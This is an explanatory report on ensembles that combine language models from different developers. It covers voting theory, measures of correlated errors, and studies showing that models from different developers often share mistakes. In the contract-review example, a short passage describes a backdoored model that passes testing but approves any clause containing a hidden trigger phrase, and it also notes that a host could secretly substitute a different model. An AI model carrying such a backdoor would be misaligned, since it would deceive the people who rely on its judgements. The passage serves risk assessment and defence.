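# Mixing AI models from different developers in one ensemble: reliability and trust when an outside model joins

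## What is a mixed ensemble, and what must be trusted when an outside model joins?

An ensemble of AI models is a group of models available for the same task, plus an aggregator, which is a rule or another model that turns their output into one result. In a mixed ensemble, the models come from more than one developer. Statisticians and engineers have polled or averaged imperfect predictors since long before language models existed, hoping that where one goes wrong the others do not. The mathematics behind that hope goes back to an eighteenth-century theorem about voting. Now the members are commercial products, and a company can put one question to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic within seconds while knowing very little about how any of them were trained.

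Mixing models is appealing because developers use different data and methods, so their models might fail on different inputs. The drawback is that each added model affects the ensemble's output, even though someone else built it and may also be running it.

### Models, developers and hosts

In this report, a model is a large language model (LLM), a program with billions of numerical parameters, set during training, that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that can act, for instance by running code, sending messages or changing files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes the same distinction, describing agents as systems with direct effects on their surroundings. The distinction matters for ensembles because the other members can outvote a bad answer, but a bad action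 may take effect before they vote.

A model's developer trains it, and its host runs it and sells access. They are often the same company, but not always. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, similarly distinguishes those who create general-purpose models from those who supply the computing to run them. It also defines a deployer as whoever builds AI into a product or service. The owner of an ensemble is usually a deployer.

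Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, even if its training data stays secret. Any firm with suitable hardware can then host it, so one model may have many hosts. The parameters of a closed model stay with its developer and the hosts it chooses. Everyone else has black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. An ensemble has many possible members. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) counted more than 182,000 language models in the public library Hugging Face in their survey of ensemble methods, *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

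### Ways of combining answers

The simplest aggregator is a majority vote, in which every member answers and the most common answer is chosen. This works well for yes-or-no answers but badly for paragraphs, since two models almost never write the same one. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) identifies the weak point of voting as the lack of a good definition of when two differing answers count as equal. Chen and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to score how similar the answers are and return the one that most resembles the rest.

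A weighted vote counts some members' votes more than others'. The weights can come from each member's record or from the confidence it reports. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison of equal votes, votes weighted by reported confidence, and votes weighted by reported confidence corrected for the models' general overconfidence. The corrected weights did slightly better than the other two.

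A router reads each question, predicts which member will handle it best, and sends it to that member alone. Engineers usually train routers on records of which models answered which questions correctly. Routing saves money, but the result can be no better than the model the router picks. Adding new models is also awkward. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers mostly test routers on a fixed set of models, while in real use models are added, removed and changed, and each change requires new calibration.

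In a cascade, the models answer one at a time, usually starting with the small, cheap ones. If a model's probability for its top answer exceeds a threshold, the cascade stops. Otherwise, the question goes to a stronger model.

In a debate, the members read one another's answers, criticise them and revise their own over several rounds, until they converge or a vote decides. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) cites earlier work by Estornell and Liu in which showing every member every answer was sometimes worse than selecting a subset.

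In the last method, mixture of agents, several models propose answers and a summariser writes one new answer from them, sometimes in repeated layers. A variant first ranks the proposals and passes only the best to the summariser. Unlike a vote, both versions can produce an answer that no member gave. However, because the summariser writes last, no other member can correct its mistakes.

In a finer-grained approach, the aggregator averages the members' probabilities for each next fragment of text as they write. This suits mixed ensembles poorly because models from different developers split text into different fragments, so their probabilities must be translated into a common vocabulary. Black-box access also may not reveal those probabilities at all. Mixed ensembles of closed models therefore mostly combine finished answers.

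### Councils in use

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small program called LLM Council. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description of it as a local web app that sends a query to several models, has them review and rank each other's work, and has a "Chairman LLM" produce the final response. VentureBeat reported that the default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, from four developers, with Gemini 3 as chair. The program removed the models' names from the answers before the ranking, so that no model could favour an answer because of the name attached to it.

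Karpathy tried it on book chapters. The members consistently ranked GPT-5.1 highest and Claude lowest, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. This is one reader's impression, and it concerns style more than correctness, but it shows that a panel's members can agree on a ranking that its owner disagrees with.

All requests pass through OpenRouter, a broker that offers many developers' models through one interface. Adding a model requires only editing one line of a configuration file, and this step doesn't test the new model. VentureBeat also noted that the program sends each query to four outside companies without stripping out personal data or keeping an audit log.

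Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, turned a similar idea into a product called Model Council in February 2026. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, the user picks three models, each answers separately, and a synthesiser arranges the results in a table of agreements, disagreements and points that only one model raised. CIOL listed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples of the available models. The answers are not put to a vote, and the user can still open each one in full. Agreement may make the reader more confident, but how much more confident they should be depends on how independently the three models reached their answers.

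Microsoft followed within weeks. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's Copilot blog, describes a feature called Council, in which an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report and a judge model summarises where they agree and differ. A companion feature, Critique, has one model draft and another review. On 100 research tasks, Critique outscored the single-model version of the same tool by 2.58 points on factual accuracy and 3.33 on breadth and depth of analysis. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from using a second developer's model or simply from adding a second pass, since a model reviewing its own draft might also have improved it.

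In Microsoft's version, an administrator must allow access to Anthropic's models before anyone can use Claude in the tool, according to Microsoft's help page. This approval means that the organisation permits the outside model, but it doesn't show how well the model will perform.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether the others are. The majority is correct if all three are right or if exactly two are:

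- all three right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- exactly two right: 3 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.384

Together that makes 0.896, so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. The error rate has fallen from 20% to 10.4% without any change to the models. Five such models would be right 94.2% of the time, and seven 96.7%.

This is a case of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the theorem two premises. Voters must be independent, and they must be competent, meaning that each has the same probability of being right and this probability is above one half. Given both, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters rises, and its probability of being right approaches 1. If competence is below one half, voting reduces reliability. For example, three independent models that are each right 40% of the time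 produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

The independence premise is the most worrying one because it is easy to assume it holds. Voters who never confer can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or shared circumstances that impair everyone's judgment. Models in an ensemble read the same prompt and the same document, and they may have learned from much of the same text. Their errors coincide more often than they would by chance, even when the models come from different developers.

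In an invented example, one question in ten contains a trap that catches all three models, and their errors on the rest are independent. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall, which requires 88.9% accuracy on the questions without a trap. The majority is then right 86.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% if the models' errors were independent on every question. Adding more models of this kind can never raise the vote's accuracy above 90%, because they all give the same wrong answer on the trapped tenth. If the models share every error, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single model.

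### A fourth model for the contract panel

Suppose a company's legal department uses a panel of three models to review contracts from suppliers. For each clause, each model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clause exposes the company to unlimited liability, and the majority decides. The department has used these models for a year and knows roughly how often each is wrong. A vendor now offers a fourth model from a developer the department has never dealt with. The model is closed, and a separate host serves it.

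More votes might seem bound to help. Under a plain majority rule this one does not, even on the friendliest assumptions. With four independent models at 80%, at least three are right on 81.9% of clauses and the panel ties on 15.4%. Settle the ties by coin toss and accuracy comes to 89.6%, exactly what three models achieved. The fourth model earns its place only if the department uses it differently, say by sending ties to a lawyer. The panel then gives a wrong answer without warning on 2.7% of clauses, where the old majority vote did so on 10.4%. (Three models could flag their splits as well, but they would split on 48% of clauses.)

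All of that requires the department to trust that the outside model is competent at this particular work. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that a model can handle indemnity clauses.

It has to trust that the model's errors differ from those of the other three. A new model that misreads the same clauses as the existing members adds confidence without adding accuracy, and it could even be one of those members under another brand. The new model must also be competent, because a coin flip's errors would be independent of the other models' errors too.

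The department can estimate both of these from answers to clauses that its lawyers have already checked. Whether the estimates still hold next month depends partly on identity, meaning that the model is the one it is said to be. A host could serve a smaller or altered model under the same name, which is known as model substitution, and the department's test results might then not apply to the model it receives. This can happen even if the developer is honest, when a different company hosts the model.

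Finally, the model must have no hidden or hostile behaviour. A backdoor is behaviour added during training that appears only on a particular trigger. A model with one could judge every test clause correctly and then approve any clause that contains a certain phrase. Measuring average accuracy would not reveal the backdoor, because the phrase would never have appeared in testing. The voting arithmetic does not cover this case either, because it applies to accidental errors, and whoever planted the backdoor chose where these errors occur.

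Existing guidance covers these four requirements unevenly. The Singapore Consensus lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including validated deployment, traceable identity and adversarial resilience, which correspond loosely to competence, identity and the absence of hostile behaviour. None of the ten is named for the remaining requirement, that members fail in different places. The Singapore Consensus also includes multi-agent systems and the supply chains behind agents among the areas where practice is least settled, and the legal department's fourth model falls under both.

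## Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Software engineers faced a version of this question decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Engineers proposed the idea for reactor shutdown systems, and Airbus used a two-version form in the flap controls of the A310. Its advocates assumed that programmers who work separately make different mistakes.

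*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. At those failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 tests on which two or more versions failed. There were 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed.

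The faults that versions shared were mostly obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer handled only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a line. Faults harm a vote only when versions fail on the same test, and versions with the same fault did not always fail together. The cosine fault made individual versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one version fail on the same test only eight times.

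The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may improve reliability less than it would if the programs failed independently, a weaker claim than that voting does not work. Supporters of the method still attacked the paper, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

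### Measuring shared error

Take an invented pair of models, A and B, that answer the same 100 questions with four options each. Each model gets 80 right.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The double fault is the share of questions that both models get wrong, here 10%. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The correlation puts that excess on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the two models fail on exactly the same questions. For two models with the same accuracy, it is the excess divided by the accuracy times the error rate:

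(0.10 − 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.375

Agreement when both are wrong is the share of the ten questions in the bottom right cell on which A and B pick the same wrong option. If they do so on six, the figure is 0.60, whereas random picks among three wrong options would give 0.33. This measure describes how often the models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the other two describe how often they are wrong on the same questions. Both affect a vote. If three of five models are wrong, the two correct models still win when the three choose different options, but lose when the three choose the same one. The measure is useless on the contract panel's yes-or-no questions, because each has only one wrong answer.

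Raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, does not show on its own whether they make the same mistakes. Two models with independent errors agree on 50% of questions if each is right half the time, and on 82% if each is right 90% of the time. Their double-fault rate, the share of questions both get wrong, falls from 25% to 1%. Comparing a strong pair with a weak pair on either measure therefore mostly compares their accuracy. Correlation adjusts for accuracy, but it cannot reach 1 when the two models differ in accuracy. If one model is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.46, even if the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger one.

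Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also separates identical mistakes from different ones. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding the products, and averaging over the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies whose errors fall evenly on the wrong options. If the probabilities are hidden, the chosen option can be treated as having probability 1. In the example above, observed agreement is then 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is 0.31. CAPA would be 0.42 if the models gave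 the same wrong answer in all ten joint errors, and 0.13 if they gave different wrong answers in all ten.

### Evidence from two leaderboards

The largest measurement comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used stored answers from two public leaderboards that rank models on standard tests. The Hugging Face data covered 349 open-weight models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from Stanford's HELM covered 71 models, many of them closed, from 15 companies, and 14,042 questions with four options.

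When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, against 12.7% for random picks. On HELM they agreed 60% of the time, against 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the random rate, so a few near-copies can't explain the result.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to this agreement. On Hugging Face, where a typical pair scored about 0.40, a shared company added 0.066 and a shared base architecture added 0.076. On HELM, a shared company added only 0.022. The HELM regression left out architecture because the developers of closed models had not published enough about it.

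On HELM, accuracy mattered more than whether two models came from the same company. The regression predicts agreement of 0.62 for two models of average accuracy from the same company, and 0.74 for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the two predictions are nearly equal, at 0.46 for the same-company pair and 0.45 for the more accurate pair from different companies. Someone who builds an ensemble from each developer's best model is therefore choosing pairs whose wrong answers tend to match.

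Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Part of this agreement may still come from how both teams define chance. They assume that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option, but a good model rules out the implausible ones. If two models have both narrowed a question to the right answer and the same wrong answer, they will always agree when both are wrong, even if their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues concede that some wrong answers are closer to correct and may attract the more accurate models. Their figures are solid evidence that capable models tend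 to choose the same wrong answers when they err, but weaker evidence that they err on the same questions.

### Does a different developer help with newer models?

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, the correlation was 0.528 within a model family and 0.459 across families. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the correlations were 0.402 and 0.380. Moving to another developer therefore reduced the correlation by about an eighth on the easier benchmarks and a twentieth on MMLU-Pro.

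Using a different model reduces shared errors much more than changing developers does. In one of Chen's comparisons, errors correlated at 0.80 among repeated answers from a single model, against 0.42 among different models of similar accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of judge models, reports that two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds, but otherwise identically, had errors that correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Its comparison of model families gave different results on different datasets, so choosing a different family did not consistently make errors more diverse. These results support adding a second model, but the evidence that it should come from a different developer is weaker.

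*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

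Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's low accuracy to correlated errors. Weak members also contributed, since the two worst models scored below 0.59 and their votes counted as much as the others'. A fairer test compares the vote with what 15 equally accurate models would achieve if their errors were independent. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75, and a majority of 15 independent models at that level would be right about 98% of the time. Shared errors account for most of the gap between that figure and the vote's actual 84%.

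The same team grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer and found that the groups followed capability more than vendor. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems, because raw agreement also counts the questions both models got right. Opus was right on 87% of questions, Gemini on 90.5% and Sonnet on 80%. If their errors were independent, Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of questions, and Opus and Sonnet on 70%, so accuracy alone would put Opus closer to Gemini.

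A fact-checking experiment avoids that problem by using error consistency, a forerunner of CAPA that corrects for accuracy. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models 300 real claims with prepared evidence. In one procedure, some models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and an auditor model judged each quotation without knowing which side had proposed it. Software then issued a verdict or abstained. The researchers expected an auditor from another family to share fewer errors with the proposers' model.

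In one experiment, using an auditor from a different developer did not reduce wrong verdicts. The proposers came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the auditor was either a Qwen model or one from Google's Gemma family. Among the claims that the Qwen model got wrong when judging alone and on which the procedure still issued a verdict, 32 of 59 verdicts were wrong with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor, a difference small enough to be chance. As solo judges, the larger Qwen model and Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for two Qwen models of different sizes. The larger Qwen model and Gemma gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

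One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. The larger Qwen model and Gemma both answered that there was not enough information, while the smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. Much of the error that the larger Qwen model and Gemma shared was this kind of strictness. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, and Pavlíček and colleagues had developed it on the smaller model, so a different prompt might have changed the pattern. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Still, members of an ensemble usually receive the same prompt, and no one could have predicted from the developers' names which of these models would take it literally.

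### Do multiple-choice questions exaggerate the effect?

Most of these figures come from multiple-choice tests, so they may overstate how often models make the same mistakes. Test writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and models that would have made unrelated mistakes in free text may all choose the same one.

The random rate is also too easy to exceed, because models have biases, such as picking options in certain positions more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that preserves each model's own distribution of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude models still tended to share confident errors on 46 graduate-level science questions, but this evidence is suggestive at best, because one of the comparisons rested on only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

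Chen tested the effect of multiple choice by asking the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model was right on every question. Without them, every model failed on 10 of the 79. Average accuracy also fell, from 0.66 to 0.51, so the questions had become harder too. With four options and dozens of models, at least one usually guesses right, so multiple choice understates how often all the models fail together (the co-failure rate).

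Coding tasks also have no answer options to choose from. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson design with language models as the programmers. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. After programs that failed any of three basic tests were removed, about two-thirds of the remaining pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. A vote of five programs from a mix of models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of that gain.

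The models' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Some of that increase is an artefact of the score Nogueira and colleagues used, which grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

Different models can make similar errors even on numerical questions, where answers have still more room to differ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities from general knowledge. The errors of different small models correlated at 0.591, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. At that correlation, averaging 30 answers from different models is equivalent to averaging 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65 independent answers.

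In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The 0.77 overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because part of every forecaster's error comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which all forecasters share. The size of the gap between models and humans is also doubtful, because the two figures come from different studies.

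*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six free-answer problems on which four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two were grading errors, because the models' answer was correct but in an unexpected form. In another, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram, which is more a difference in units than a misconception. The models also shared real misconceptions. All four set up a problem about a rotating object in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, and all four left the same details of spatial arrangement out of a chemical's name.

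The objection is right that a figure like the Colombian 87% depends on there being few options, some of them chosen to be tempting, and should not be applied to free text. But the separate finding that models from different developers fail on the same questions also holds for code, estimates and open-ended science.

### Why the errors coincide

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public text, distil or fine-tune from common base models, and evaluate against common test suites. Others add that capable models may converge on similar behaviour whatever their origins. The evidence for these explanations is uneven.

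Common ancestry is the best-supported explanation for shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the language model behind the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. This explanation is also consistent with the added agreement between models that share an architecture and the similar errors of judges trained from one base model. Models from different companies can also share ancestry without anyone announcing it. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Distillation from another developer's model could produce such a match, but so could other kinds of borrowing, and it isn't possible to tell which from the answers alone.

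Shared web data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but this is almost untested. Developers of closed models do not publish their training data, so researchers cannot compare the overlap in data with the overlap in errors. In the Colombian benchmark, one question depended on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues judged too recent for the models' training data, and only one of 15 models answered it correctly. This is a small clue that models can share gaps in their training data as well as misconceptions. Knight and Leveson's students had no such training data in common and still made the same subtle errors, so shared errors do not require overlapping data.

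Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues each found that models from different developers share more errors as their accuracy rises, which suggests convergence. In a coding experiment, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The least similar pair they name, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from different developers. The two findings may be compatible, since multiple choice leaves a capable model few ways to be wrong, while a program can fail in many. But the link between capability and shared error has not yet been shown to hold generally, so the best models cannot be assumed to always make the worst ensemble partners.

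Some of the overlap in mistakes comes from the questions themselves. The hardest Colombian items included several that referred to missing documents, one that contradicted itself, and two where the right answer was "both" or "none". Faulty answer keys also inflate shared error, because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. But this effect can be small. In the Fermi estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of items as possible label errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

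Real tasks contain such flaws too, so the distinction between a bad question and a bad answer matters in practice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of judge that made the same errors when marking work. It lists literal reading, unstated marking conventions, shared training and disagreement among the human markers as possible causes, but reports that its data cannot tell them apart. An ambiguous indemnity clause could mislead every model on the contract panel for any of those reasons.

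To separate the causes, a study would have to train comparable models on different data and see whether their errors diverge. All of these studies instead compared finished models, whose data, ancestry and ability vary together. The legal department can therefore judge whether the fourth model makes different mistakes better by counting the clauses that it and the current members both get wrong than by looking at its vendor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that such a measurement is no longer valid once any of the models is updated.

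## When does a mixed ensemble beat its best member?

The owner of an ensemble could use its best member alone and pay for one answer instead of several, so beating the average member is not enough to justify mixing. In June 2024, researchers reported that a mix of open-weight models beat its best member by a wide margin. In February 2025, a team at Princeton got better results than the mix by asking one model the same question six times.

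### Six models, or one model six times

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a three-layer design in which six models first answer a prompt separately. Each model then reads all six answers and writes a new one, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B merges the new answers into a final version. The team tested the ensemble on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based evaluator compares answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own, correcting for length. It won 65.1% of these comparisons, against 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for WizardLM, the best of the six members.

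Wang and colleagues tested whether variety mattered by running a two-layer version with either six different models or six samples from one model. The mix scored 61.3% and the single model 56.7%. The single model was apparently Qwen1.5-110B, which has the same score elsewhere in the paper. When WizardLM supplied the proposals instead, the score was 63.8%, higher than the mix's.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes Self-MoA, an alternative to mixing models in which a summariser merges several answers from the strongest model. Six WizardLM answers merged by Qwen1.5-110B scored 65.7%, while a two-layer mix of all six models scored 59.1%. In the same comparison, WizardLM alone scored 53.1% and the other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so the mix had replaced five WizardLM drafts with drafts from weaker models.

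AlpacaEval measures which answer an evaluator prefers, so Li and colleagues also used three tests with right and wrong answers. MMLU covers general knowledge, CRUX asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions, and MATH consists of competition math problems. They chose three small models, each the strongest on a different test, and tried 13 mixes of six proposals. Qwen2-7B, the general-purpose model of the three, merged the proposals.

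| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixes on that test | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best model, merged by Qwen2-7B | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Six answers from the best model, merged by the same model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Mixing beat the best single model on MMLU but not on the other two benchmarks. Part of the loss on MATH came from the summariser, Qwen2-7B, which is much weaker at mathematics than the specialist whose answers it merged. Even with six proposals from the specialist, Qwen2-7B's merged answers were less accurate than a single answer from the specialist.

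Choosing the best model for each test requires knowing which kind of question is coming. When Li and colleagues pooled the three tests, the best single model averaged 54.7%. All 13 mixes beat it, and the best mix averaged 60.0%. However, using Qwen2-7B to merge six answers from that single model gave 59.7%, so most of the gain was available without mixing the proposers.

Despite its name, Self-MoA can also use more than one model. The winning design on AlpacaEval combined Microsoft's WizardLM with Alibaba's Qwen. On MMLU, Qwen2-7B scored 71.3% when it merged six answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 70.7% when it merged three answers from each model, and 69.0% when it merged its own answers. The two models were almost equally accurate alone. These results are evidence against using proposers of unequal quality, but not against adding a model from a second developer.

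In another of the team's tests, the effect of adding a second model depended on how accurate that model was. The team first merged 30 answers from Qwen2-7B. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen2-7B, raised the score by around 2 points, but adding DeepSeek-Coder, which was 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

### What weaker votes cost

A plain vote has no summariser to discount a bad answer, so weak members do more harm. Suppose one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and two others on 70%, with independent errors. The majority is right in three cases:

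- all three right: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441
- the best model and one other right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.378
- the best model wrong, both others right: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049

The ensemble's accuracy is 86.8%, worse than the best model alone. The two weaker models correct the best one on 4.9% of questions but wrongly overrule it on 8.1% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Weighting the votes can prevent this loss. Suppose the best model answers yes and the others answer no. If yes is right, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If no is right, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. Unless there was already a reason to expect a no, yes is the better bet. More generally, an independent voter with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p* / (1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have the weight

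ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* credits the proof that these log-odds weights are optimal to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The 90% model gets a weight of 2.20 and the 70% models get 0.85 each. The weaker models' combined weight is 1.69, so they can never outvote the best one, and the ensemble scores 90%, the same as its best member.

Better partners, or more of them, would change the result. Two partners that are each right 75% of the time can tie with the best model when they agree against it, because each has 3 to 1 odds of being right, and 3 × 3 equals the best model's odds of 9 to 1. With three independent partners at 70%, the weighted vote overrules the best model only when all three agree against it, and the vote is right 91% of the time overall, compared with 90% for the best model alone.

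Shared errors can reverse that small gain. If the three 70% models always give the same answer, the formula counts that answer three times. Their combined weight of 2.54 then outvotes the best model whenever they disagree with it, and accuracy falls to 70%.

In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) works out what any combination of two models has to achieve to beat the stronger one, whether or not their errors are independent. Let *r* be the share of questions that only the weaker model answers correctly, and *d* the share that only the stronger model answers correctly. Questions that both answer correctly add equally to their accuracy, so the difference in accuracy, Δ, is exactly *d* − *r*. Because *d* is always larger than *r*, there are more questions where combining the models could lose the stronger model's right answer than questions where it could correct a wrong one.

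Suppose the combination turns a fraction *α* of the possible rescues into right answers, and a fraction *γ* of the possible damage into wrong ones. Its gain over the stronger model is approximately *αr* − *γd*. The approximation leaves out questions that both models get right or both get wrong alone, where combining them rarely changes the outcome. The gain is positive only if

*α* / *γ* > 1 + Δ / *r*

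For independent models that are 90% and 80% accurate, *r* is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the ratio must exceed 2.25. If shared errors halve *r*, the ratio must exceed 3.5. An aggregator always loses accuracy if it cannot tell when the weaker model is right, because it then adopts that model's rescues and mistakes at the same rate.

Ali tested a version of this rule on ten open-weight models. After calibration on one science test, its predicted gains had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the actual gains on a second. On digital-forensics tasks in which the models used tools, the correlation was 0.84. The rule is useful for choosing between pairs, but the size of any one pair's gain still needs to be measured.

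### The questions that every member gets wrong

Even a perfect way of choosing among the members' answers has a limit. If every member is wrong on a question, a vote, a router or a cascade must also be wrong, because each of them returns one of the members' answers. Chen, whose June 2026 study covered 67 models from 21 providers, calls the share of such questions *β*. This is the co-failure rate, and no rule of this kind can exceed an accuracy of 1 − *β*. The largest possible gain over the best member is therefore

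(1 − *β*) − best member's accuracy = best member's error rate − *β*

A summariser can write an answer that no member gave, so this ceiling does not apply to mixture of agents.

Chen uses a simple model, known as a common shock, to show why adding members may not lower *β*. A share *π* of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability *e*. With *m* models,

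*β* = *π* + (1 − *π*) × *e*^*m*

In the earlier example of trapped questions, *π* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.111, so each model is wrong 20% of the time. Three models all fail on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 10.1% of questions, and adding more models can't bring that rate below 10%. If the models' errors were completely independent at the same 20% rate, three models would all fail on 0.8% of questions, and ten on about one in ten million.

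With three or more models, *β* cannot be estimated from the error correlations between pairs, which are the figures most studies report. As an example, two invented ensembles of three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In both, every model is right on 80 questions and every pair of models fails together on ten, so all the pairwise correlations are 0.375.

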